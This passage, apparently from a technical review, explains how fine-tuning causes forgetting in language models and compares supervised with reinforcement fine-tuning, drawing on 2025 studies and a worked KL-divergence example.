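A small shift leaves every γ close to 1, so fine-tuning on the target can improve performance on the source. In a simulation with two features, one unchanged and one rotated, source performance got worse only when the rotated feature pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

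Distance alone doesn't determine forgetting. When Deng and colleagues artificially rotated BERT's internal features, forgetting was high near 180° but lowest around 90°, even though 90° is a larger change than 45°. The results on real text are probably a better guide to ordinary use, but they come from one small model and one source genre, and the exception for travel writing has no clear explanation.

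### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

How much a language model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce correct answers written by someone else. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a model had to follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Accuracy on the changed version rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning. In a card game, the model trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10 and was tested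 with values of 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy on the changed version rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared models that performed similarly on a new task and found that those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, a measure of how far the probabilities of the answers had moved.

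Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and gives two different right answers 30% and 10% of the time. The smallest change that removes the wrong answer, measured by the KL divergence of the new model from the old, keeps the right answers in the same ratio, so their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The divergence is then ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If every supervised example uses the rarer right answer, training pushes that answer's probability toward 100% and the divergence toward ln 10, or about 2.3. Both models are always right on this question, but the second has moved much further from the original.

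On this account, supervised fine-tuning should cause little forgetting if its examples are close to what the model would have written. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a simple image task by constructing supervised examples that solved the task with the smallest possible divergence. Training on these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly attributes the lower forgetting of reinforcement learning in language models to training on the model's own answers rather than to other parts of the algorithm. It also finds that answers from a slightly older version of the model may be enough.

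*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also disputes the claim that supervised fine-tuning merely memorizes. It repeated the card game and added a box-pushing puzzle. Much of the apparent failure came from using the same instructions in every training example, so the model could fit the examples without using the instructions. With varied instructions, supervised fine-tuning generalized well to new ones, and examples with worked-out reasoning helped on harder versions of the tasks. The large gap that Chu and colleagues found therefore seems to reflect the training examples at least as much as the training method.

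Reinforcement fine-tuning has almost nothing to reinforce if the model almost never produces a right answer, a limitation that matters most under large shifts. Chu and colleagues needed some supervised fine-tuning first, so that their model would give answers in a usable format. A model that starts at 5% on wildlife photographs may similarly need supervised examples before it can learn much from its own attempts.
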